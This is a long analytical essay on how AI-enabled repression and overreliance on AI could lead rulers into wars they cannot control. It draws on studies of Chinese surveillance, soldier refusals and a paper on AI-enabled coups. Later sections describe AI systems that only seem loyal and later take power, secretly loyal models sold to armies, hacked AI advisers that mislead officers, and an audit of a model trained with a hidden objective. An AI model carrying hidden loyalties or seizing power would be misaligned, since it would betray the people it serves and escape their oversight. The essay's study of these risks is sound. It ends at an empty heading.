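# How AI overdependence and domestic repression could lead to uncontrolled conflict

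## The argument and its parts

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both policing and war. They use it to search camera footage for faces, pick out forbidden posts online, find targets in satellite images and suggest plans to commanders. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases.

Several political scientists, military analysts and AI risk researchers worry about governments that rely too heavily on AI. Their concerns can be combined into one argument, which none of them makes in full. The argument is that AI makes it easier for a government to repress its people, and that repression and AI then leave leaders badly informed, or free of the people who used to restrain them. Such leaders, the argument goes, enter wars that they cannot control. The parts of this argument come from research on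 dictatorships, studies of China's armed forces and work on the dangers of advanced AI, and the writers disagree on important points.

### Basic terms

Repression is a state's use or threat of coercion against people under its rule to deter political opposition. It includes surveillance and censorship used for this purpose. For example, police are repressing opposition when they read strike organisers' messages and arrest two of them as a warning, but not when they read messages to catch a burglar.

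Overdependence on AI means relying on a system more than its tested reliability justifies, or relying on it so much that people can no longer do or check the work without it. An air-defence crew is overdependent if it trusts target-recognition software that nobody has tested against decoys, even if the crew could identify targets well without it. A supply staff whose planning software has never failed is also overdependent once the last officer who can plan without it retires.

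Automation bias is people's habit of accepting a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. For example, a radar operator might hear an aircraft identify itself as an airliner but still treat it as hostile because his screen labels it that way.

An uncontrolled conflict is fighting that starts, spreads or continues in ways that the political leaders on at least one side did not intend and cannot readily stop. This includes a war that a leader starts on purpose and then cannot end. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent and accidental escalation, according to the abstract in Small Wars Journal.

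Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to treat the act as escalation. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by researchers at Georgetown University, describes a possible case in which an army floods social media with false signals, or disrupts commercial satellite imagery, to confuse its enemy's AI tools. The army may think of this as a trick, but the enemy may take it for the start of an attack. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act, as when a drone loses its navigation signal and bombs a village across the border.

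### Two routes to the same war

The argument runs along two routes, which share a beginning and an end. In the misinformed-ruler route, leaders fight because they have a false picture of the world:

1. A government builds AI into its police work and its armed forces.
2. Repression spoils the government's information, because citizens hide their opinions and officials hide bad news.
3. Leaders trust AI systems that learned from this information.
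4. They misjudge an opponent, or their own army, and go to war.
5. Machines do part of the deciding and fighting, and the leaders cannot limit or end the war.

In the unchecked-ruler route, leaders fight because nobody is left to stop them:

1. A government builds AI into its police work and its armed forces.
2. AI takes over the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants who could have refused an order.
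3. Fewer limits remain on repression and on war.
4. The leader starts a war that those people would have blocked.
5. Machines do part of the deciding and fighting, and the leaders cannot limit or end the war.

One way to tell the two routes apart is to ask what would have prevented the war. The ruler was misinformed if an honest briefing would have been enough, and unchecked if he understood the situation and only a mutiny or a vote would have stopped him. Real cases could mix the two, since a general who can safely refuse an order can usually also safely report bad news.

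Older work on crises, unrelated to machines, gives step 5 some support. HCSS's *Back to the Brink*, a study of escalation, describes how a crisis reinforces itself once it has begun, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right even where the original stakes were different. A sceptic can cite *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an October 2024 essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, which argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which a software fault starts a war. It is a much weaker objection to the two routes above, because in both of them a leader gives the order but fails to foresee or control the war that follows.

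War can also increase the repression and reliance on AI that helped to cause it. It gives a government reasons to censor news of losses and to treat opposition as disloyalty. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes two ways that wars other than those between great powers could deepen reliance on AI. Time pressure and scarcity may push armies to deploy AI before they have made it safe, and in fragile states a long war may wear down institutions until AI systems take the place of people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. The paper calls both effects plausible but conditional, and notes that the second could shrink or even reverse where AI assists people and human oversight stays effective.

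GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* raises the possibility that officials could invent threats to justify a conflict, using the same kind of fabricated images and stories that are used to smear opponents at home.

### Who argues which part

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that machine learning tends to misinform autocrats by reflecting their own prejudices back to them, and that it could strengthen factions that favour territorial conquest. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later described the essay's bold statements as "plausibility claims", which is a good reason to be cautious about relying on them alone.

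*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, a March 2025 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, applies similar reasoning to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It argues that officers filter what they report to their superiors, that planning software may learn from the filtered reports, and that China could enter a war over Taiwan with false confidence.

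Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persists among senior officers, the PLA's leaders could turn to AI for command and control (C2) to get around disloyalty. C2 refers to the people, procedures and systems through which military leaders receive information and direct forces. She expects such a move to raise the risk of escalation, although she thinks AI-enabled command is a long way off.

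Most of the unchecked-ruler route comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that even dictators depend on other people, and that AI that could replace those people would let a very small group seize and hold a state.

These authors make different arguments, some of which conflict. Farrell and colleagues and the Foreign Policy Research Institute expect reliance on AI to weaken an authoritarian government, while Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to give rulers firmer control than any before them. Both could be right about the same ruler, who would be secure at home but wrong about the world. That combination would be especially dangerous, but nobody has shown that it follows from either argument.

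The two routes also assume different levels of AI capability. The misinformed-ruler route requires only mediocre AI, provided that leaders trust it. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, with abilities "far beyond" those of April 2025, when they wrote. Better AI might help a ruler catch falsified reports, if he allowed it to contradict him. So the two routes may become dangerous at different times, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

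The sources also don't cover the whole argument. Davidson and colleagues write about coups, so the step from unchecked power at home to war abroad needs evidence from elsewhere. The Foreign Policy Research Institute is mainly concerned with officers who fear their superiors, which is a narrower problem than a whole population that has learned to keep quiet.

The argument also covers democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI cuts the cost and labour of surveillance under any form of government, and that authoritarian practices also occur outside autocracies. Davidson and colleagues think AI-enabled coups could happen in established democracies. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* treats dependence on AI and weaker accountability in the United States as one problem, in which AI wears down both citizens' capacity to think and their ability to hold power to account.

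A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American company that sells AI to governments, involved both domestic and military uses of AI. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, talks broke down after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given his reasons in an essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He rules out domestic mass surveillance absolutely, and his main worry about military AI is too few "fingers on the button", which is the same danger as in the unchecked-ruler route.

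### Who depends on what

"Dependence on AI" can refer to three different relationships, and an argument that slides between them will look stronger than it is.

Soldiers can come to depend on AI tools. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes its use of AI-driven simulations and planning as a substitute for experience. The Cipher Brief reports that most military AI systems work only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. An army that depends on these tools would probably fight worse than its leaders expected. The familiar remedy is to train without them.

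Leaders can also come to depend on AI for advice. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, write about AI in decisions to resort to force, where bad advice does the most harm. An army could fight very well without its software and still be sent to war because a president believed an AI forecast. Field drills would not prevent this. The president needs a close adviser who can question the forecast without being fired.

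A regime can depend on AI for its survival. Suppose a ruler has replaced most of his police with automated surveillance and most of his guards with machines. He can no longer switch the systems off to repair a fault, or hand them to independent inspectors, without risking his rule. This is the hardest kind of dependence to undo, because the person with the authority to reduce it has the most to lose. It is also the most speculative of the three, because it requires much of the automation that Davidson and colleagues foresee.

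The main dependence in the misinformed-ruler route is leaders' reliance on AI for advice, while in the unchecked-ruler route it is the regime's reliance on AI for its survival. Soldiers' reliance on AI tools matters to both routes at step 5, after fighting has begun. Evidence that Chinese officers rely on planning software is therefore, by itself, of little use in judging whether China's leaders would believe a bad forecast.

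### How to judge a chain of steps

Long arguments of this kind persuade people because each step sounds reasonable. The trouble is that all the steps have to happen. The probability of a whole chain is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose that each of the five steps in the misinformed-ruler route is 70% likely given the ones before it. The numbers are invented, here and in the variations below. Then

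0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

and the chain holds together about 17% of the time. Every step is more likely than not, and the whole still fails five times in six. With 90% at each step the answer is 59%, and with 50% it is 3%. A single weak step does as much damage as several middling ones: four steps at 90% and one at 20% give 13%. It therefore pays to look for the weakest step before arguing about the others.

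It is easy to forget that each step's probability should be estimated given the steps before it. A government that already rules through fear and has filled its ministries with AI is more likely than an average government to trust that AI in a crisis, so the right figure for step 3 may be well above one's first guess. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, faced the same problem in estimating a different risk, that AI systems seeking power for themselves could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave his first premise 65%, his second 80% given the first, and his third 40% given both, for a product of about 21% before the remaining premises are included.

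Carlsmith also listed ways the method can mislead. People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises tend to lower the answer. The conclusion may also come true when some of the premises are false, so he treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. He added that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold.

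Alternative routes raise the total probability. The unchecked-ruler route shares steps 1 and 5 with the original route. If it also has a 17% chance, with each step still at 70%, and only the three middle steps vary independently, the chance of at least one route occurring is about 28%. Treating the routes as fully independent would give about 31%, and adding their chances would give 34% because it double-counts the cases in which both occur.

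Adding probabilities can mislead as easily as multiplying them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost anything look likely.

Kempkey and colleagues use a chain of this sort to examine how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the rate at which great powers get involved, the rate of escalation, and one minus the rate of de-escalation. The last factor accounts for people backing down, and any estimate for step 5 also has to include the crises in which they do. Kempkey and colleagues make no such calculation for loss of control over advanced AI, because they think the mechanisms are too speculative for even rough numbers.

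A further correction is needed to isolate the risk that AI adds, because misinformed rulers started wars long before machine learning. Farrell and colleagues cite Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which seems to have rested on a misjudgment of Ukrainian morale and Russian strength, and they do not blame AI for it. If a repressive government without AI had a 12% chance of ending up in the same kind of war, then AI would account for five of the 17 percentage points, and the other 12 would come from the old problem of dictators whom nobody dares to correct.

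## How AI makes repression cheaper

Both routes to war begin with a government that builds AI into its police work. This matters to the argument only if AI lets the government repress more people, or the same number with less money and fewer staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on a huge number of people to watch others. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) points out that such a bureaucracy is expensive and that its agents may threaten the ruler. Digital surveillance needs fewer agents and is easier to hide.

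### From collecting data to making an arrest

In AI-assisted repression, the police collect data, link it to individuals, flag people or posts, and act on the flags. AI saves a different kind of work at each of these four steps and adds a different kind of error.

Machines collected much of the surveillance data before AI was involved. Under China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that began in 1998, ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, railway stations and airports let the police track where people go without having officers follow them. Face recognition can produce similar records from ordinary camera footage, without anyone showing a card. Gaps in these records are hard to see, because someone who wears a mask or borrows a phone leaves no trace and can look to the police like someone who stayed at home.

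The police can do little with a record until they know who it is about. A detective might once have spent days showing a photograph around a neighbourhood, whereas software can compare it with every ID photograph in a database. But the number of false matches grows with the size of the database. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a face-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. If such software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons (an invented figure), a search of 30 million records would return about 30 wrong people for each photograph. The police could check them all, which would use up some of the labour they saved, or risk pursuing the wrong person.

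Flagging software gives each person or post a score, and the police look into those that score above a threshold they choose. This saves them from reading millions of files, but it produces many false alarms when the people they want are rare. In a city of 10 million with 1,000 protest organisers, software that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would give the police a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred people on the list would be an organiser. Raising the threshold until the software flags 50% of organisers and 0.01% of everyone else would shrink the list to 500 organisers and about 1,000 others, which is short enough to use but leaves out half the organisers.

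AI saves least at the last step, taking action, unless a computer can act alone, such as by deleting a post. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to complain to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the Golden Shield system alerts the local police, who still have to send officers to stop the trip. The added danger is that officers will act on an alert without checking it. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six AI systems in six countries, found that human oversight can become ineffective when officials don't follow the rules closely.

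### What language models add

The Golden Shield's internet monitoring relied on keyword searches. A search for "strike" will catch a conversation about baseball and miss a walkout that the organisers call a picnic. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can often use the rest of the conversation to work out what such words mean. It can also summarise a person's file and list the people they write to most.

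AI could greatly reduce the labour needed to read people's messages. A police officer who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If the people of a large city send 100 million messages a day, the police would need more than 17,000 officers to read them all. Governments would not pay for that, so most messages went unread even when the state had copies.

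The journalist James Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. After spending billions of dollars, the only success it could show Congress was detecting a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball thinks language models have removed this limit on analysis. He also notes that most criticism of mass surveillance assumed it didn't work very well.

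*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that state surveillance systems already involve classifying text, judging its sentiment, picking out names, mapping social networks and writing code. A government that once had to buy or build a separate tool for each of these ordinary tasks can now use one general-purpose model for all of them.

Language models can also make mistakes, such as taking a joke for a threat or including details in a summary that were not in the messages. These errors may be harder to catch than a bad keyword match, because the officer sees a fluent paragraph and would have to check it against the original messages, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

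### Evidence from China

Surveillance's effect on protest is difficult to measure because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Places with more face recognition might therefore have more protest even if the software works. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020, along with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition firms.

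The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area between a county and a province) with itself over time, and allowed for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. They then repeated the test using only the unrest that they could predict from local weather at times when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people take to the streets, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This estimate was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

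They also used weather to measure the effect of police AI on later protests, by looking at what happened when conditions favoured unrest in places that had already bought different amounts of it. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined stock cut it by about half. Cameras made no difference without AI, and neither did AI that public hospitals, schools and banks had bought. This last result makes it less likely that AI purchases were merely a sign of a capable local government.

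The result for AI and cameras together is more robust than the result for AI alone, which is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions the researchers report. The findings could also be skewed if police forces with more AI were better at keeping unrest out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some are more politically sensitive than others. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

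The study also has direct evidence that, a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of recruits into desk jobs instead of patrols. Police demand also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting. One police force's purchases may well make the technology better and cheaper for others.

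In Xu's account, every dictator can either keep people content with welfare and public services or arrest those most likely to organise against him. Arrests are cheaper if he knows whom to arrest, but people hide their opinions from him. Surveillance helps him identify likely organisers, so Xu expected it to lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they got parts of the Golden Shield. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group later spent 11.6% more on public security relative to the others. Using a more cautious method that accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, Xu found an increase of 3.6%.

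The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, close to doubling the average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, that is only about 60 extra prisoners a year, though the database is certainly incomplete. Even a small number of arrests may have a large effect if they remove the few people who could have organised many others.

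Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in counties with the Golden Shield surveillance system, and this shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. The total cost of keeping order can therefore fall even as police budgets rise. But the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and the local budgets in the study don't include that cost. The Chinese state as a whole therefore saved less than local governments did, and may have saved nothing.

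Xu's evidence is also mostly about older technology: population databases, ID tracking, keyword searches and cameras. Face recognition arrived late in the period. The evidence supports the claim that a government represses more when it knows more about individuals, but it gives little indication of how much AI in particular adds. *AI-tocracy* is the better source for that.

The two studies could both be right, even though one finds more spending on security and the other finds less hiring. If technology makes each arrest cheaper, the police may use some of the saving to arrest more people.

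### Surveillance for export, and Russia's war

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. For the 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues counted 1,636 deals in face-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were the buyers in 44% of China's deals and 24% of America's.

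Countries that bought Chinese systems also tended to become less free, for example by barring opposition parties from elections. This correlation doesn't show that the systems caused the change, since a government that has decided to crush its opponents might both buy cameras and ban parties. Spending figures are even weaker evidence of results. According to iAfrica's report on a study from the Institute of Development Studies, 11 African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance, which shows demand for the technology but not how well it works.

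Successful repression may also be hard to see in statistics on violence. An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024) that autocracies could look less violent because they stop unrest before it starts. A fall in arrests or beatings could then mean that a government had become either gentler or better at preventing unrest.

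Russia fits the whole argument most closely because its government has repressed opposition at home and fought a war that went badly. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Russia's Oculus project automatically detects text to suppress online content, and monitors people who share forbidden material. Another Russian system, Sfera, is one of the six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*.

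The effect of such tools on the war is a matter of inference. Face recognition could help a government at war by letting police identify people at an anti-war march and visit them before the next one, which would make it politically easier to keep fighting. Police could also use street cameras to find men who had ignored a call-up notice, which would make it easier to replace lost soldiers. Both uses are plausible in Russia, but small protests would not prove that the technology worked, because long prison sentences, emigration and real support for the war could also keep protests small. A convincing test would need a comparison like the Chinese one, between places that had more and less surveillance before the war began. Even a strong result would help explain how Russia kept fighting, but not why it invaded.

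### Surveillance in democracies

Ball describes a hypothetical in which the US government uses AI against a protest. Federal agencies buy commercial data and use it to put names to anonymous social media accounts. Hundreds of AI-run accounts join the private chat groups where people are planning the march, and by the time it begins, the police have loaded the organisers' faces into their cameras. Ball says that all the technology exists and is already in widespread use. An agency would still have to combine these technologies into a working system, and their existence does not show that any agency has done so.

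The documented uses are narrower. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that the United States has moved to collect and analyse more data for immigration policing. In early 2025 the government reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts, in an effort known as "Catch and Revoke". This comes close to repression as defined here, because people who fear losing their visas have a reason to keep quiet about politics. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* says that face-recognition tools such as Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify have helped to identify and punish protesters, but it carries less weight because it is an opinion essay and describes no particular cases.

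Much of what intelligence agencies do with AI is secret, so Privacy International, which concentrates on Britain, pieced its account together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that the agencies can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships and track people's movements, and it criticises the British government for exempting them from many of its rules on AI.

Other writers mainly warn about the future. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights now survive only through "the good fortune of incompetence". If he is right, better software threatens liberty even if no law changes.

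That may be too pessimistic, because democracies have ways to push back. Xu notes that after Snowden's leaks, Congress passed a law in 2015 that significantly curtailed government surveillance of phone calls. The *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, published by the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, describes Indian police scanning crowds at youth protests from vans with face-recognition cameras. Activists have contested the practice, and a case is before the Delhi High Court. Beraja and colleagues' 2023 study of exports found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. But its data stop in 2021, before language models made it practical to read everyone's messages.

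Legal protections also have gaps. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that systems under central control, especially in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. When many organisations share a system, it can be unclear who is responsible for its misuse. A court can more easily order one police force to stop using a camera network than trace the network's footage through a private company and a dozen other forces.

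### Where AI repression fails

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) accepts that digital surveillance can silence people and expose opponents, at least in the short run, but doubts that it can predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. Any such system needs a threshold for flagging people, as in the example of the 1,000 organisers, and a ruler has to choose between harassing more innocent people and missing more of his enemies. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. It argues that more data and better engineering cannot remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour, and officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by.

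The trade-off never disappears, but it can become much less severe. If better software could flag 90% of the organisers and only 0.01% of everyone else, the police would get a list of 900 organisers and about 1,000 others, down from 100,000 others with the first version. The police can also phone or visit people in doubtful cases instead of arresting them, which makes fewer enemies. Xu argues that rulers have good reason to prefer repression that few people notice.

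Anastasopoulos and Lian expect repression of innocent people to cause a backlash, but most of the Chinese evidence suggests that fear outweighs backlash. Prefectures with more police AI had less unrest than others when the weather favoured it. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu drew on an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion to argue that digital surveillance deters political participation. He added that it can spread without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

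The best example of a backlash is the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to search for. On 7 December the government announced a broad relaxation of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control too far and then abruptly loosens it.

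The protests show that people under heavy surveillance can still rise up in many cities at once. *AI-tocracy* could not have captured this, since its data end in 2020, and a system that prevents most small protests might still fail to stop a rare large one. But the protests are weaker evidence about the errors of predictive software, because people were angry about the lockdowns themselves and the government was also under economic strain.

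The claim that citizens adapt has better support. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking rules. In Xu's study, the gap in political prisoners between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide. The data cannot show which explanation is right, although the first would mean the police had succeeded and the second that they had failed.

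How people adapt may depend on the technology. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, distinguishes between visible cameras, which lead people to restrain themselves or move out of view, and algorithms that let the police identify people and intervene. This distinction would fit the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras reduced unrest only when combined with AI. It would also mean that wearing a mask or moving to the next street is a poor defence against a system that can recognise someone from their messages and contacts.

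The point about officials is plausible but harder to test. Beijing judges local officials partly on whether they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them a reason to target too many people and to hide their failures. Since March 2022, the central government has required large platforms to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion. Anastasopoulos and Lian take this requirement as a sign that the regime is struggling to decide how much error to tolerate, but it could equally show that the regime is learning to manage the problem.

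Even where surveillance works, it may gradually make the government's information worse. Xu warns that when people see others arrested for their opinions, they may hide their own more carefully, so a ruler who can find current opponents may know less about what everyone else thinks.

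## Replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse

A government can use cheap surveillance to identify people to arrest, but it still needs police officers, soldiers, clerks and prison guards to carry out the arrests and detentions. A ruler who loses the cooperation of these workers can lose power within days. In the unchecked-ruler route, AI takes over their jobs, so the ruler no longer needs them.

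### When soldiers refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop them, although some of the militiamen had refused to turn up. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party chief, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal only partly explains why the march went ahead, since nobody gave a final order to shoot. But a crackdown needed militiamen to turn up, a local official to act and leaders to take responsibility, and it was doubtful that any of them would.

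A refusal limits a ruler only if he can't find someone else to do the job. Four months earlier, China's leaders had overcome a clearer refusal. Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people in the city. A court later sent Xu to prison.

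In January 2011, President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia after police shootings failed to end a month of protests and the army did not join the crackdown. Early accounts credited General Rachid Ammar with refusing an order to fire on protesters, but later ones dispute whether he received such an order.

Bellin (2012), in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, argues that whether an army fires on protesters depends largely on its ties to the ruler and on the crowd it faces. Tunisia's officers had no family or religious bond with Ben Ali and could expect to keep their careers without him. In Syria, officers from the president's own Alawite minority held key commands and had far more to lose if he fell, and their units fired on protesters. Shooting also does an army more harm when the crowd is large and peaceful. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil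 Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. A campaign's success may also cause some of the defections, because soldiers have good reason to desert a ruler who is already losing.

### Fifty teams or five

Suppose that a crackdown fails unless every team carries out its orders, and that each team complies with probability 0.95. (These numbers, and the variations below, are invented.) If the teams decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

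50 teams: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

5 teams: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A ruler who replaces 45 of his 50 teams with machines that always obey therefore raises his chance of success from about 8% to about 77%, even if the remaining soldiers are no more loyal than before.

But soldiers don't decide independently. They hear the same news, have relatives in the same crowds and watch what other units do. Suppose that every team complies on nine days in ten, but on the tenth the mood has turned and each team has only a 50% chance of complying. Each team still complies 95% of the time overall, but all 50 comply together only about 90.0% of the time, and all five about 90.3%. Replacing 45 teams barely helps the ruler, because on the bad day at least one of the remaining five will probably refuse. He would have to replace nearly all of the teams to be safe.

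The results also depend heavily on the assumption that every team must comply. If the ruler can manage with any 45 of the 50, as China's leaders managed without Xu Qinxian, he succeeds about 96% of the time when teams refuse independently, but still only about 90% of the time with the shared bad day. So once a ruler can work around a few refusals, a change of mood across the whole army is better protection than isolated refusals.

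Copies of one AI model would behave more alike than any group of soldiers. If one of a thousand drones running the same model would refuse an order, the others probably would too. A ruler can't rehearse a massacre with conscripts without alarming them, but he could test the model in private beforehand and retrain it if it refused.

### How machines could take over

In their Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe an AI workforce loyal to one person. They assume AI that can do physical as well as mental work, including robots that fully replace soldiers. They calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain in its use of computing power by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies. They also cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 with mass production, though they accept that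 robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Their argument holds even if AI developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because a ruler could stage a coup with machines that only seemed loyal and lose power to them afterwards.

The change begins when two rival countries rush into partial automation because each fears falling behind. The head of state, who is often also the formal commander of the armed forces, asks for machines that obey him, and the designers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority. When he gives an unlawful order, some of the machines carry it out. He doesn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces didn't intervene. Once in power, he can use AI workers to break strikes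 and eventually to replace the people who helped him.

A few battalions would give a plotter less assurance than it seems, because an army that is one-tenth automated still has nine-tenths of its soldiers, who have to decide whether to intervene. Each will be guessing what the others will do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could use AI to influence those guesses too, by hacking the AI adviser that most officers use so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters would not need robots for this, but officers would have to be in the habit of trusting the same software.

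AI could replace civil servants first. An official can work slowly, interpret an instruction narrowly, leak it or resign, and a ruler who replaces him with obedient software no longer faces that resistance. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Counting votes and drafting letters seem much easier to automate than patrolling a city, so replacing officials depends less on distant technology.

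### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state without a coup. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that depends on taxing wages has reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and to avoid driving them to strike. If AI does most of the work, the government can tax the companies that own it instead. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear from voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each ministry might automate just to save money.

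Davidson and colleagues compare the effect with the "resource curse", the theory that governments living off oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, so this evidence doesn't cover a state that no longer needed any of them.

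### Whom a ruler would still need

An automated force needs mechanics, chips, electricity, spare parts and secure software, and the people who provide them could also refuse. A soldier facing a crowd can see what he has been told to do and can stop at once. A mechanic services a drone without knowing where it will fly days later, and if he then goes on strike, the fleet may take weeks to break down. Maintainers are therefore a weak check on a single night of violence but a stronger one on a long occupation or war. A foreign chip supplier could have more influence than either soldiers or mechanics if the ruler had no stockpile and no other seller.

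An automated force also depends on its software, so whoever trains the model, or can break into it, may be able to take control of the whole force at once. Forethought treats this as a separate route to a coup, in which a company executive builds AI systems that are secretly loyal to him and sells them to an army. It says that hidden loyalties would currently be hard to insert without anyone noticing, but expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI development.

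In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, did not. A ruler who bought a sealed system from a supplier would lack the same access.

Such fear could keep a cautious ruler from automating his guards. He could also divide the work among several companies so that none could overthrow him alone, much as dictators have long set rival security services to watch each other. But each extra company would add another group of people who might refuse his orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that democracies also use several suppliers, to guard against secret loyalties.

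### Machines that refuse

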